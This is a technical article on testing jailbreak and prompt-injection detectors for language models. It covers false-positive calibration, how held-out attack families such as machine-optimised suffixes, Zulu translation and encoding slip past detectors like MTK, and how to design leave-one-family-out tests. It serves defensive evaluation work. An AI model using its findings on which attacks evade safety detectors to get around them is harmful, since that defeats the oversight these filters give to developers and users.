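A classifier can do well on average over held-out families and still miss one of them almost completely. If it catches every attack from eleven families and none from a twelfth, its mean detection rate is 91.7%. Tehabsim and colleagues looked for such gaps in four detectors that read a language model's internal signals and in a filter for improbable text, using four language models and twelve jailbreak families. The detectors' reference data contained no examples of these families, so the test in effect held out all twelve at once.

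### How the main detector scores a prompt

Most of the detailed results concern MTK, a detector that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, designed to work without any jailbreak examples. MTK compares each prompt with a reference bank of 800 harmless prompts and 800 openly harmful ones:

1. The language model reads the prompt, and MTK records the activations at the last token in each layer.
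2. In each layer, MTK sorts the 1,600 reference prompts from nearest to furthest and averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless ones.
3. An isolation forest, a method for scoring how unusual a list of numbers is, compares these averages with the ones that harmless prompts produce.

The average position in one layer is

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) × Σ mⱼ

where k is 10 and mⱼ is the number of harmful reference prompts nearer than the j-th nearest harmless one. If the ten nearest reference prompts are all harmless, they hold positions 1 to 10 and r is 5.5. Zhang and colleagues expected jailbreaks to lie near harmful prompts in some layers and near harmless ones in others, which would give an unusual series of averages. On Llama-2, MTK's mean AUROC over ten attack methods was 0.94.

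The other three internal detectors also rely on what harmful prompts look like inside the model. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients (the changes that training on the prompt would make to the model's parameters) with those of safe and unsafe examples. HiddenDetect measures how closely the activations resemble those that precede a refusal. The third is a linear probe that Tehabsim and colleagues trained on MTK's reference bank.

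### Thresholds that fail on real users

Two collections of prompts determine the threshold. If R is the reference data, C is a calibration set of benign prompts and s(x; R) is the score of prompt x, the threshold for a target false-positive rate α is

τ(R, C) = Q_(1−α)({s(x; R) : x ∈ C})

where Q_(1−α) is the (1 − α) quantile. Changing C moves only the threshold, but changing R changes the scores themselves.

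Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a target false positive rate (FPR) of 5% on 200 curated prompts from Dolly, then measured the FPR on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
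| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With a threshold based on 200 prompts, chance alone could push the measured rate to about 9%, but most of these rates are higher. The small number of calibration prompts doesn't explain them either, because MTK raised fewer false alarms when calibrated on equally small samples of ToxicChat than with the Dolly threshold. Thresholds also carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, another collection of real prompts, than from Dolly to either.

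For MTK and the probe, part of the cause is that Dolly also supplied 300 of the harmless reference prompts. New Dolly prompts resemble those references and get low scores, so the threshold is too low for prompts from other sources. Fomin's probe had a similar problem with the Enron emails.

The overlap also affects a result that Zhang and colleagues present as a strength. They tested detectors on OR-Bench prompts, which sound harmful but aren't, with thresholds set on Dolly. SelfDefend, a rival that uses a second language model to judge the prompt, flagged 4% of ordinary Dolly prompts and 55% of the OR-Bench prompts. MTK flagged 5% and 2%. But 200 prompts in MTK's reference bank come from OR-Bench, so both benign test sets came from sources that MTK had already used. When Zhang and colleagues gave the rivals OR-Bench prompts as additional benign data, SelfDefend's rate fell to 26%, so the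 shared source probably doesn't fully explain MTK's lead. Still, an FPR is an average over kinds of benign text, and MTK's was low on these two kinds but above 20% on text from real users for three of the four language models.

With thresholds set on ToxicChat instead, MTK's FPR was 3.2% to 5.4%, and its mean detection rate over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of its apparent success came from a threshold so low that it also flagged many ordinary users.

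Detectors for AI agents have the same weakness. Liu found that ProtectAI v2, at its default threshold, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench. PIGuard gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a message confirming a password change. Detectors that raised more false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to raise more on the other, so developers can benefit from calibrating on tool outputs, even those from a different agent.

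The threshold can also end up too high. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) trained detectors on records of agents' tool calls in four domains and tested them on a fifth. One detector, which converts each step into an embedding, had an AUROC of at least 0.904 in every held-out domain. At the threshold from training, its FPR rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three domains, and in the other two its detection rate fell from 79.6% to 34.5% (banking) and 62.0% (email).

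The threshold could be reset on traffic from the new domain, but nobody has labelled that traffic yet. Abbasi and colleagues tried choosing the threshold that reproduced the old alert rate on 200 unlabelled sessions. This helped only partly, and when 2% of sessions contained attacks, it reduced one neural network's detection rate to between 12.3% and 27.3%.

### Attacks that score just below the threshold

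Setting the threshold on real users' prompts fixed MTK's false alarms but exposed large differences between families. The table gives the AUROC, and the detection rate at a target FPR of 5%, for five of the twelve families. SAA combines a written template with a machine-optimised suffix, Zulu translates the request into Zulu, and DrAttack breaks the request into pieces. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates, and PAIR uses an attacker model to rewrite the request.

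| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |
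| **Mean of all twelve** | **0.935, 57.0%** | **0.962, 74.2%** | **0.943, 60.8%** | **0.912, 55.4%** |

MTK caught one of 500 SAA attacks on Llama-3, even though its mean detection rate was higher on that model than on the other three. AUROC was also a poor indicator of missed attacks. On Llama-2, SAA's AUROC was slightly higher than PAIR's, but MTK caught 11.4% of SAA attacks compared with 76.8% of PAIR attacks.

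A small example shows how a detector can combine an AUROC of 0.942 with a detection rate of 11%. Take 1,000 benign prompts and 100 attacks. Eleven attacks each outscore 955 of the benign prompts, and the other 89 each outscore 940. The AUROC is the share of all attack–benign pairs in which the attack scores higher:

(11 × 955 + 89 × 940)/(100 × 1,000) = 0.942

A 5% budget allows the detector to flag the 50 highest-scoring benign prompts. Only 45 benign prompts score above the eleven highest-scoring attacks, so the detector catches these eleven. The other 89 attacks score below 60 benign prompts, so it misses them. If the developer lowered the threshold until the detector flagged 61 benign prompts, it would catch all 100 attacks.

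MTK's scores for SAA on Llama-2 followed this pattern closely. As the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, the detection rate rose from 11.4% to 100%. The higher FPR would add 22,000 false alarms per million benign prompts. Because so many attacks lie close to the threshold, a slightly different calibration sample could have given a very different detection rate. Tehabsim and colleagues consider the miss on Llama-3 stable. If all the SAA attacks on Llama-3 had the same score, an AUROC of 0.918 would put 8.2% of benign prompts above them, well over the false-positive budget.

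The released SAA prompts all make the same harmful request and differ mainly in their suffixes, which could explain why their scores are so close. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore combined the SAA templates and suffixes with 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5% and 96.9% on the two Llama models but 6.7% on Vicuna. So the suffixes hid attacks that MTK could otherwise detect on the Llama models, while the rest of the prompt was enough to get past MTK on Vicuna.

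The researchers didn't optimise the suffixes again for the new requests, so some of these prompts may not have worked as jailbreaks. More generally, a missed attack may not lead to a harmful answer. In a manual check of 40 answers that HarmBench's grading had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

### Ranking failures and threshold failures

Some low detection rates instead come from ranking failures, in which attacks tend to score below benign prompts. For SAA on Llama-3, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090, far worse than guessing, and no threshold can turn such scores into a useful detector. MTK had a threshold failure on the same attacks. It scored them above most benign prompts, but enough benign prompts scored higher still that a threshold low enough to catch the attacks would exceed the false-positive limit.

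A developer with a ranking failure needs a different signal or different training data. With a threshold failure, the developer can accept more false alarms, or find out what the highest-scoring benign prompts have in common and try to lower their scores. If the developer set the threshold using the wrong kind of traffic, recalibrating it may be enough.

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) gives an example of each outcome. Its guardrails screened robot instructions using thresholds set on chat prompts. The researchers then set new thresholds on 71 harmless robot instructions. This closed most of the gap for harmful instructions on which the guardrails already had AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00. But when an instruction only implied the harm, the robot's model still completed the task without being flagged in 50% to 90% of runs, at FPRs of 1.4% to 2.8%. Allowing an FPR of 9.9% reduced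 this to between 13% and 62%. Because there were only 71 harmless instructions, one or two of them determined the stricter thresholds.

### Detection at a 1% false-positive rate

An FPR of 5% is higher than many companies would accept. When Tehabsim and colleagues lowered the target to 1%, the best internal detector on any language model, the linear probe on Llama-3, caught an average of 41.6% of attacks across the twelve families. MTK had the highest mean AUROC in the study, 0.962 on the same model, but caught an average of 17.4%.

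Some detectors that caught most attacks from a family at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% caught almost none at 1%. GradSafe's detection of SAA on Llama-2 fell from 81.2% to zero, and MTK's on Mistral fell from 100% to 0.2%. Zhang and colleagues report a 74% detection rate for MTK at an FPR of 1%, but that figure covers only GCG.

Internal detectors also missed most prompts in some families other than SAA. At the 5% target, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and language model had at least one family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%, not counting families with fewer than 50 prompts. Nine combinations still had such a family when SAA was excluded, and Zulu was among these families in eight of the nine. The comparison between detectors isn't fair, because Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt HiddenDetect, and also had to adapt GradSafe for every model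 except Llama-2.

An average can also hide a detector's strength. The filter for improbable text had a mean AUROC of only 0.521 to 0.595, barely better than guessing. Yet it caught every SAA attack on three of the four language models, even at the 1% target, because the suffixes look nothing like ordinary text. A developer comparing mean scores would have discarded the only detector that reliably caught this family.

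Poor detection at strict thresholds is common but may not be inevitable. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the same weakness in most existing detectors for models that process images, with detection rates often close to zero. The paper's own detector remained competitive on every attack in that test.

Average scores can be broken down by more than attack family. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, divided harmful requests by whether the protected model would answer them. A language model rewrote 647 requests so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent. The protected model, Gemma-4-31B, answered 340 of the indirect versions in at least one of eight attempts, but only 12 of the blunt ones.

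An attention probe on that model, with its threshold set to flag 1% of benign WildChat prompts, caught 45% of the indirect requests, although its AUROC on them was 0.92. It caught 71% of those the model refused and 22% of those it answered, so most of the requests it caught were ones the model refused anyway. The probe missed more of the answered requests because it relies on the model's activations, which contained a weaker signal of harm when the wording was softer.

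### Putting the missed family into the reference bank

A developer who discovers that a detector misses SAA will want to fit it on some SAA examples. Tehabsim and colleagues tested how this affects detection of the other families. They replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with SAA-style prompts, none of which were in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. Each time, they refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold for an FPR of 5%.

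The table gives the detection rate for SAA, followed by the mean for the other eleven families. Each figure is an average over three reference banks, so the first row differs from the earlier results.

| Reference bank | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.2%, 78.5% | 43.8%, 47.2% | 1.1%, 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary harmful prompts replaced | 0.0%, 55.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 0.9%, 55.9% |
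| 200 SAA-style prompts added in their place | 70.6%, 56.4% | 100%, 72.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% | 100%, 49.2% |

On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the mean for the other eleven families fell by about six percentage points. The mean over all twelve rose from 72% to 75%, so a developer who looked only at that mean would have seen an improvement. The same happened on Vicuna. On Llama-2, the control lowered the other families' mean just as much, so the loss there seems to come from removing the old prompts rather than from adding SAA.

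On Mistral, the change lowered detection of SAA itself and cut the mean detection rate for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. With shuffled and random versions of the SAA-style prompts, that mean was 12.0% and 13.8%, respectively. The control accounts for only five or six percentage points of the loss.

MTK's formula shows why the new prompts had such a strong effect on SAA detection. If all 200 new prompts are nearer to an SAA attack than any harmless reference prompt is, every mⱼ is at least 200 and r is at least 205.5, compared with 5.5 when the nearest ten reference prompts are harmless. The isolation forest would score such a value as very unusual. Before the change, SAA attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna had fewer harmful reference prompts near them than benign prompts did. On Mistral they had more, which fits MTK's better detection of SAA there. None of this explains why detection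 of the other families collapsed.

The experiment included a control and kept the bank the same size, so it is good evidence that the choice of reference prompts caused the changes. The evidence applies to MTK, which uses harmful prompts as landmarks and does not learn from labelled attacks. Because the new prompts replaced old ones, the experiment does not measure the effect of simply enlarging the bank.

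Even random changes to the bank may matter. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew it at random and kept everything else fixed, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. For many families, however, the differences between banks were no larger than the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. Zhang and colleagues had also varied the bank's size and sources and concluded that MTK performed consistently well, but they judged this by AUROC. In Tehabsim and colleagues' runs, mean AUROC changed relatively little even when detection of a single family changed completely.

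Some of the variation came from faulty data. On Llama-2, three entries in the pool of harmful prompts contained formatting errors and often ranked close to SAA attacks. The more of these entries a bank included, the higher its AUROC for SAA. Replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUROC. The errors had little to do with the low detection rate at the 5% target, but they improved MTK's ranking of SAA attacks for a reason unrelated to harm.

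Other detectors, such as AdaptiveGuard, can learn to catch a missed kind of attack without getting worse at catching the rest. When Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of each request, its detection of the requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 98%. It also caught more attacks on benchmarks it had not trained on, but raised more false alarms on harmless text. Karne first tried to reduce the false alarms by training on harmless prompts from a benchmark of alarming-sounding questions. This erased all the gains on the other benchmarks, because the guardrail learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of safety. Training on harmless requests written at the same three levels of explicitness worked better. The final version caught 89% of the requests that Gemma answered and kept its gains on the benchmarks it had not trained on.

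## How to run and read a leave-one-family-out test

A basic leave-one-family-out test needs only attacks labelled by family and a program that removes one family at a time, retrains the classifier on the rest and scores it on the removed attacks. But the result also depends on how the tester divided the attacks into families, which requests the attacks share, and what data the tester used to choose settings and thresholds. Mistakes in these choices can hide a large gap between performance on familiar and held-out families, or create a false one.

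### Grouping attacks by mechanism

The tester should group attacks by how they work, because the test is meant to simulate a new attack method. Grouping them by topic would test the classifier on new subject matter instead. Grouping them by the program that generated them may leave held-out attacks that closely resemble the training attacks, since two programs can produce much the same kind of prompt.

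*PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of the attacker's goal, how the text reaches the model or what search method produced it. Its six classes are manipulated instructions (such as an order to ignore earlier ones), imitations of a trusted source, disguised text, social pressure, fictional roles or situations, and constraints on the form of the answer. A machine-optimised suffix usually counts as disguised text because of what it looks like. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families based on mechanism but doesn't include such automated attacks in them, so a tester using its list would hold out a different set of prompts.

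A single label never describes an attack fully. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes each of its 22 attack families on six scales, including where the attack enters, which part of the agent it targets and how it unfolds over time. The tester has to split on one label but can use the others to break down the results. The point of entry is especially worth keeping, since PIGuard caught nearly all the injections in one benchmark and almost none in another that placed them in tool outputs.

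Most attacks also combine mechanisms. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, and only 38.3% belonged to a single class. Of the 252 templates that contained disguised text, only 4 used no other mechanism. If a tester gives each attack only its main label, a role-play prompt written in base64 may count as role-play and stay in training when encoding is supposed to be held out. The tester should therefore remove every training attack that uses the held-out mechanism, even as a secondary one. The tester should also report a separate score for test attacks that use only that mechanism, because a classifier could catch a mixed attack by its familiar part. Some mechanisms are too common to hold out. Almost every prompt injection contains a direct command, for example, so removing all the attacks that contain one would leave hardly any training data.

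The tester can check the family labels by clustering the templates. This involves converting each template into an embedding, grouping templates whose embeddings lie close together, and comparing the groups with the families. Ordinary embeddings mostly reflect topic, so the tester should first remove the harmful request from each template where possible. Damianakis and Psounis also instructed their embedding model to represent how a prompt was constructed instead of what it asked for. This improved the match, but agreement with their classes was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Careless labelling probably doesn't explain the shortfall, because one author independently labelled 300 attacks and the two sets of labels agreed closely.

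Clusters can't determine where an attack family ends, but they show which family boundaries to check. If two families fall into one cluster, the tester should hold them out together at least once. If one family forms two distant clusters, each cluster needs its own score.

### Splitting requests before adding the attacks

Duplicates can make the gap too small or too large. If a request for malware appears as role-play in training and in base64 in the test, the classifier may recognise the request, which makes the held-out score too high and the gap too small. If near-copies of a role-play template appear in both training and test data, the score for role-play as a known family is too high, which makes the gap too large.

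Kisielewicz and colleagues acknowledge the second problem in their study of web attacks. They split known attacks by their exact text, so two encodings of the same malicious string could end up on opposite sides of the split. For one of their statistical checks, they reduced each string to a skeleton by decoding it, lowercasing it and replacing each run of punctuation with a space. Splitting by skeleton would have kept the variants together.

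For prompts, the easiest solution is to split the requests before applying any attack method. If a tester has 500 harmful requests and five methods, they can assign 300 requests to training and 200 to testing, then apply every method to every request. This gives 1,500 training attacks and 1,000 test attacks, and no test request appears in training in any form. The tester should also divide the templates within each method, so that the score for a known family measures how well the classifier detects new examples rather than familiar wording. Collections like that of Maple and colleagues, who applied every method to the same requests, suit this design. With attacks collected from the internet, the tester has to find shared requests by searching for similar text.

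Benign data needs the same treatment. Fomin found that 10.5% of the samples in the 18 datasets had exact duplicates in another dataset. All the duplicates were benign, and many were common instructions or email headers. A held-out benign dataset may therefore be partly in the training data.

### Keeping the family out of every decision

An attack family can influence a classifier without appearing in its training data. If the tester tries ten designs and keeps the one that does best on encoded attacks, its score on those attacks is too high because they were used to choose it. Tehabsim and colleagues avoided this problem when choosing which layer of the language model their probe should read. They compared layers only on the probe's own reference prompts.

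A stricter approach repeats the family holdout inside each round. When encoding is the held-out family, the tester leaves out each of the other four families in turn, picks the settings with the best average score, and only then scores the encoded attacks. With five families, this adds 20 training runs for each combination of settings, which is practical for probes but often not for large guardrails.

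Information about the held-out family can also leak through the tester, who may redesign the classifier or regroup the families after seeing the held-out scores. Kisielewicz and colleagues wrote down their main comparisons before their first held-out run, but added some models afterwards. Where attacks have reliable dates, the tester can also remove training attacks newer than the held-out family, since they may be based on it.

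Thresholds are easier to protect because the tester can set them using only benign prompts. Methods that also use known attacks may give false confidence. Kisielewicz and colleagues tried a rule designed to let through at most 5% of attacks, but that guarantee covered only attacks like those used to set the rule. With ModernBERT, the rule let through 1.2% of attacks from known families but 65% of path traversal attacks when that family was held out.

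The tester should also keep at least one source of benign text out of both training and calibration. Otherwise the test can't show how the classifier treats unfamiliar users, and a classifier that flags anything unlike its benign training data will appear to catch new attacks. In the study by Kisielewicz and colleagues, 68% of benign test requests matched a training request in website, address and request type. False alarms also varied widely among websites. Of the 21 sites with at least 50 benign test requests, the Jev model flagged nothing on 11 but flagged 88% of requests on another, whose software kept sending a stray pair of braces. The false-positive rate (FPR) on new traffic often differs from the one the threshold was set for, so the tester should report the FPR measured on the unfamiliar source alongside each detection rate.

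A very low target FPR requires a lot of benign data. With 10,000 calibration requests and a target of 0.1%, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, which Kisielewicz and colleagues considered too few. They scored 73,491 requests instead, which put about 73 above the threshold.

### Training with and without the family

To measure a holdout gap, the tester scores the same attacks with two classifiers, one trained with the attack family and one without it. If the two scores came from different prompts, the gap might only reflect harder held-out prompts.

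The training sets also have to be the same size. In the design above, a classifier trained on all five families has 1,500 attacks, while one trained on four has 1,200. The tester can fix this by giving the first classifier 240 attacks from each family, or 1,200 in all. The correction matters most when one family makes up much of the data. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51% of the recorded dialogues. Removing that family would cut the attack data roughly in half, and a classifier might then do worse on everything.

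One classifier trained on all five families can provide every known-family score. Five more provide the held-out scores, so a full test requires six training runs.

One test isn't enough, because training involves chance. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT ten times on the same data with path traversal held out. At an FPR of 5%, detection of traversal ranged from 50% to 81%, although every run caught at least 98.4% of attacks from the known families. Many different models can fit the training data about equally well, and training doesn't favor those that also handle an unfamiliar attack. Even repeating a run with the same random seed produced a different model, because the graphics processor's calculations weren't exactly reproducible. With five seeds, the full test takes 30 training runs. The tester should report the range for each family as well as the average.

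The tester should then report the detection rate for each family, using the same target FPR for both classifiers. The target can change the conclusion. One of the ModernBERT models caught 81% of held-out traversal attacks at an FPR of 5%, but only 6% at 0.1%. The 5% result would be of little use to a company that can review only one in a thousand benign requests.

Results on small families need a margin of error, even when they are perfect. Several detectors in that study caught every held-out Shellshock attack, which exploits a flaw in a common command-line program. There were so few that the 95% interval for the detection rate extended down to 85%.

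### Models that may have seen the family already

Removing an attack family from the fine-tuning data doesn't remove what a pretrained model may already have learned about it. The language model underneath a guardrail may have been pretrained on published jailbreaks or articles about them. Similarly, a probe's training data may contain no role-play attacks, but the developers of the model it monitors may have used them in safety training, which affects the activations the probe reads. In both cases, the held-out score may be higher than it would be for a truly new method.

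A leave-one-family-out test keeps the attack family out of the classifier's own training data, but not necessarily out of the underlying model's. The test is still useful to a company that fine-tunes an existing model, because the company can see how its choice of training attacks affects the model. It is a weaker guide to how the classifier would handle an attack method invented after the underlying model was trained.

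The tester can reduce the problem by starting from a general-purpose model instead of an existing guardrail, whose developers may have trained it on the same attacks. Attacks published after the model's training data ended provide a better test, but there are usually few of them and most use old ideas, as with the nine exploits that postdate Jev. The tester could also use an older model, but the one Kisielewicz and colleagues tried couldn't do the task.

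Exposure during pretraining doesn't guarantee detection either. Path traversal is an old and widely documented attack, so ModernBERT's pretraining may well have included examples, but the fine-tuned versions still missed between a fifth and half of these attacks. A large gap is therefore informative even when the tester can't rule out earlier exposure, though a small gap is much harder to interpret.

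### How closeness between families changes the result

A held-out family is easier to catch if something like it remains in training. *BASIS* (2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers trained probes on one of six types of prompt injection and tested them on the other five, and the probes ranked attacks above benign prompts perfectly every time. But the types were quite similar. They included an instruction to ignore earlier text, a fake completion of the original task, and a combined injection. A tester who held out one of these six and found no gap would learn little about how well the classifier catches ciphers or role-play.

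Detection can transfer better in one direction than in the other. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) tested detectors on the output of language models other than the one they had been trained on. A detector trained on a small Qwen model's output had an AUROC of 0.95 on a slightly larger Qwen model, but 0.52 on Google's Gemma, which is close to guessing. Training on Gemma and testing on the small Qwen model gave 0.60. The same may be true of attack families. Training on elaborate role-play might help a classifier catch simple role-play more than the other way round.

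Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, measured closeness numerically. They wanted to detect, from a series of attack prompts, when an attacker had switched to a method for which the defender had no data. They call an attack method used against a particular language model a source. For each known source, their software stores the model's activations on a set of calibration prompts. When a new prompt x arrives, it measures how far x lies from the centre of each source, allowing for how much that source's prompts vary. It then converts the distance into a conformal p-value:

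p_k(x) = (1 + number of calibration prompts from source k at least as far out as x)/(n_k + 1)

where n_k is the number of calibration prompts for source k. If there are 99 and four of them lie at least as far out as the new prompt, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. A low value means the prompt would be unusual for that source.

One unusual prompt could be chance, so the software averages −log p over the last ten prompts for each known source. The lowest average belongs to the source that best matches those prompts. If it stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, the software raises an alarm. The threshold in the main version of this experiment was about 2.39, equivalent to a geometric mean p-value of 0.09 for the best-matching source. Because every known source must match poorly, most switches between two known methods don't set off the alarm.

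The researchers held out eleven attack methods in turn, including GCG, PAIR, human-written jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. They completed 330 combinations across two sets of harmful requests, four language models and five random seeds. The software detected the held-out method in 46.7% of test series. It raised an alarm in none of the 1,835 series that used one known method throughout, and in 3.5% of the series that switched between two known methods.

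The chance of detecting a new method depended almost entirely on its distance from the nearest known source. For each held-out method, Qian and colleagues calculated the average −log p against every known source, took the lowest average and subtracted the threshold. Across the eleven methods, this measure correlated at 0.98 with the rate at which the software detected the switch. In their theory, the average distance from all known sources matters much less, because a single close match is enough to explain the new prompts.

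The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. The distance is calculated from the same p-values that trigger the alarm, so the two were almost bound to move together. Qian and colleagues call it an observational association. They also already had results on unseen methods when they designed the main split. A second split gave 0.981, but it reused the same prompts and activations.

More importantly, the software measures whether a source is new, not whether a prompt is harmful. Every prompt in these tests came from an attack source, and a series of harmless questions might well look new too. A new method that resembles a known one is hard to recognise as new, but the resemblance probably helps a safety classifier trained on the known one catch it. The study doesn't measure holdout gaps, so it doesn't test this.

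A novelty signal can still help a little. Kisielewicz and colleagues gave ModernBERT a second signal, the distance from a request to its nearest class of training data, while keeping the FPR at 5%. Detection of held-out traversal attacks rose from 81% to 87%, and detection of each other family changed by at most four percentage points. When Qian and colleagues replayed recorded attacks, adding their monitor to the MTK detector raised the share of originally successful attacks that the system intercepted from 39.7% to 47.1%, assuming a stricter review stops every attack it receives. But after an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the series to that review, so it could intercept more attacks without identifying which prompts were harmful.

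After holding out each family alone, a tester can run a second set of rounds that holds out each family together with the one most similar to it. Fomin's probe, for example, missed far more harmful requests when two similar datasets were both held out than when only one was. Holding out one family estimates performance against a variation on a known method, while holding out both is a better guide to performance against a less familiar method.

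### A worked example

Suppose a tester has five families with 200 test attacks each, and measures detection at an FPR of 1%, averaged over several seeds.

| Family | Detected when in training | Detected when held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play framing | 97% | 91% | 6 |
| Translation | 95% | 88% | 7 |
| Encoding | 96% | 12% | 84 |
| Machine-optimised suffixes | 98% | 94% | 4 |
| Decomposition | 94% | 70% | 24 |
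| **Mean** | **96%** | **71%** | **25** |

A tester who treats the 1,000 test prompts as independent would calculate the margin of error for the held-out rate as

1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29/1,000) = 0.028

and report 71%, plus or minus 3 points. A tester who treats the families as the sample has only five observations. The gaps have a standard deviation of 33.9 points, so the 95% interval for the mean gap is

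25 ± 2.78 × 33.9/√5 = 25 ± 42

or about −17 to 67 points. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five observations give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The same method gives 71 ± 43 points for the held-out detection rate, compared with the first tester's 71 ± 3.

The narrow margin shows roughly how much the score would change if the tester wrote 1,000 new prompts using the same five methods. Someone who wants to know about unfamiliar attacks needs the wide margin, which shows how much the score might change with five different methods drawn from the same pool.

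For estimating performance on attack methods in general, the 1,000 prompts aren't independent, because results within a family tend to be similar. Once the classifier has missed a few dozen encoded prompts, another encoded prompt adds almost no information. The standard error across families is 15.3 points, about the same as for a sample of nine independent prompts (0.71 × 0.29/0.153² ≈ 8.8).

Writing more prompts would therefore barely narrow the interval. Increasing the number of families to 20, with the same spread, would reduce the margin for the mean gap from 42 points to about 16.

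All five gaps are positive, which would happen only once in 32 tries if positive and negative gaps were equally likely. This is fair evidence that leaving a family out of training usually hurts. The lower limit of −17 doesn't make it plausible that leaving families out helps, because the calculation assumes that gaps follow a bell curve, and one gap of 84 among four much smaller ones is far from that shape. The results show very little about how much leaving a family out hurts on average. The five gaps add up to 125 points, 84 of them from encoding alone, and the median gap is 7.

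Predicting the result for a sixth family is harder still. The standard calculation gives a 95% range of 0% to 100% detection. The tester could instead estimate how often a new method would get more than half its attacks past the classifier. One of the five families did so here, which is consistent with a true share of about 1% to 72%.

Even these intervals assume the families are a random sample of the methods attackers will use. They aren't, because the tester picked from published methods, and an attacker will look for one that works. Kisielewicz and colleagues had only three families large enough for their main comparisons, and they limit their intervals to those three.

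The results for individual families are much firmer. The margin for encoding is about 5 points, so chance in the choice of prompts can't explain a rate of 12%. That margin could be too small if the 200 encoded prompts came from a handful of templates. A cluster bootstrap can check this by repeatedly drawing whole templates at random, with all their prompts, and recalculating the score each time. The spread of those scores gives a more realistic margin. A useful report on this classifier would begin with the table and say that encoding needs attention, since the mean of 71% describes only one of the five families well, decomposition.

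### What the gaps say about overfitting

A classifier has overfitted to known red-team methods if it has learned features of those attacks instead of what makes a request harmful. Such a classifier should show a large gap for every family. If detection fell from about 95% to 30% whichever family was held out of training, the ordinary test score would mostly reflect familiarity with the attacks.

But the families may also have so little in common that no classifier could learn to detect one from examples of the others. The tester can check by asking a capable language model whether the held-out attacks are harmful. If the model recognises them, as several models did with requests that probes had missed, the prompts contain enough information to identify them as harmful, and overfitting becomes the better explanation. If the model fails too, the attacks may be hard to recognise without examples.

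A large gap can also come from the threshold. With traversal attacks held out, ModernBERT's average AUROC on them was 0.889, while a detector based on character sequences had 0.553. The second detector had learned almost nothing that applied to traversal. ModernBERT ranked most traversal attacks above most benign requests but often scored them too low to flag, so the detection rate alone overstated its failure.

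Small gaps suggest that the classifier has learned something the families share, which is evidence against overfitting. But the shared feature may have nothing to do with harm. It could be an unusual encoding, or a difference between the attacks and one familiar source of benign text. The system prompt theft detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* missed almost no attacks from held-out families, but its benign training and test prompts came from one pool. Gaps can also be small because the training set contains a closely related family, because different families use the same requests, or because the pretraining data included attacks from the held-out family.

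A small gap may mean that the classifier is poor. If it catches 30% of a family's attacks after training on that family and 28% when the family is held out, the gap is only 2 points, but the classifier misses most of the attacks either way. The tester should therefore always report both detection rates with the gap.

Small gaps don't rule out a serious failure, even for a good classifier. If a classifier did well on all five families in a test, up to 45% of other attack methods could still defeat it, at 95% confidence and assuming the families are a random sample. With eleven families, the figure would be 24%. Fomin warns against treating a small gap as a guarantee of safety in use, because attackers adapt and ordinary traffic changes.

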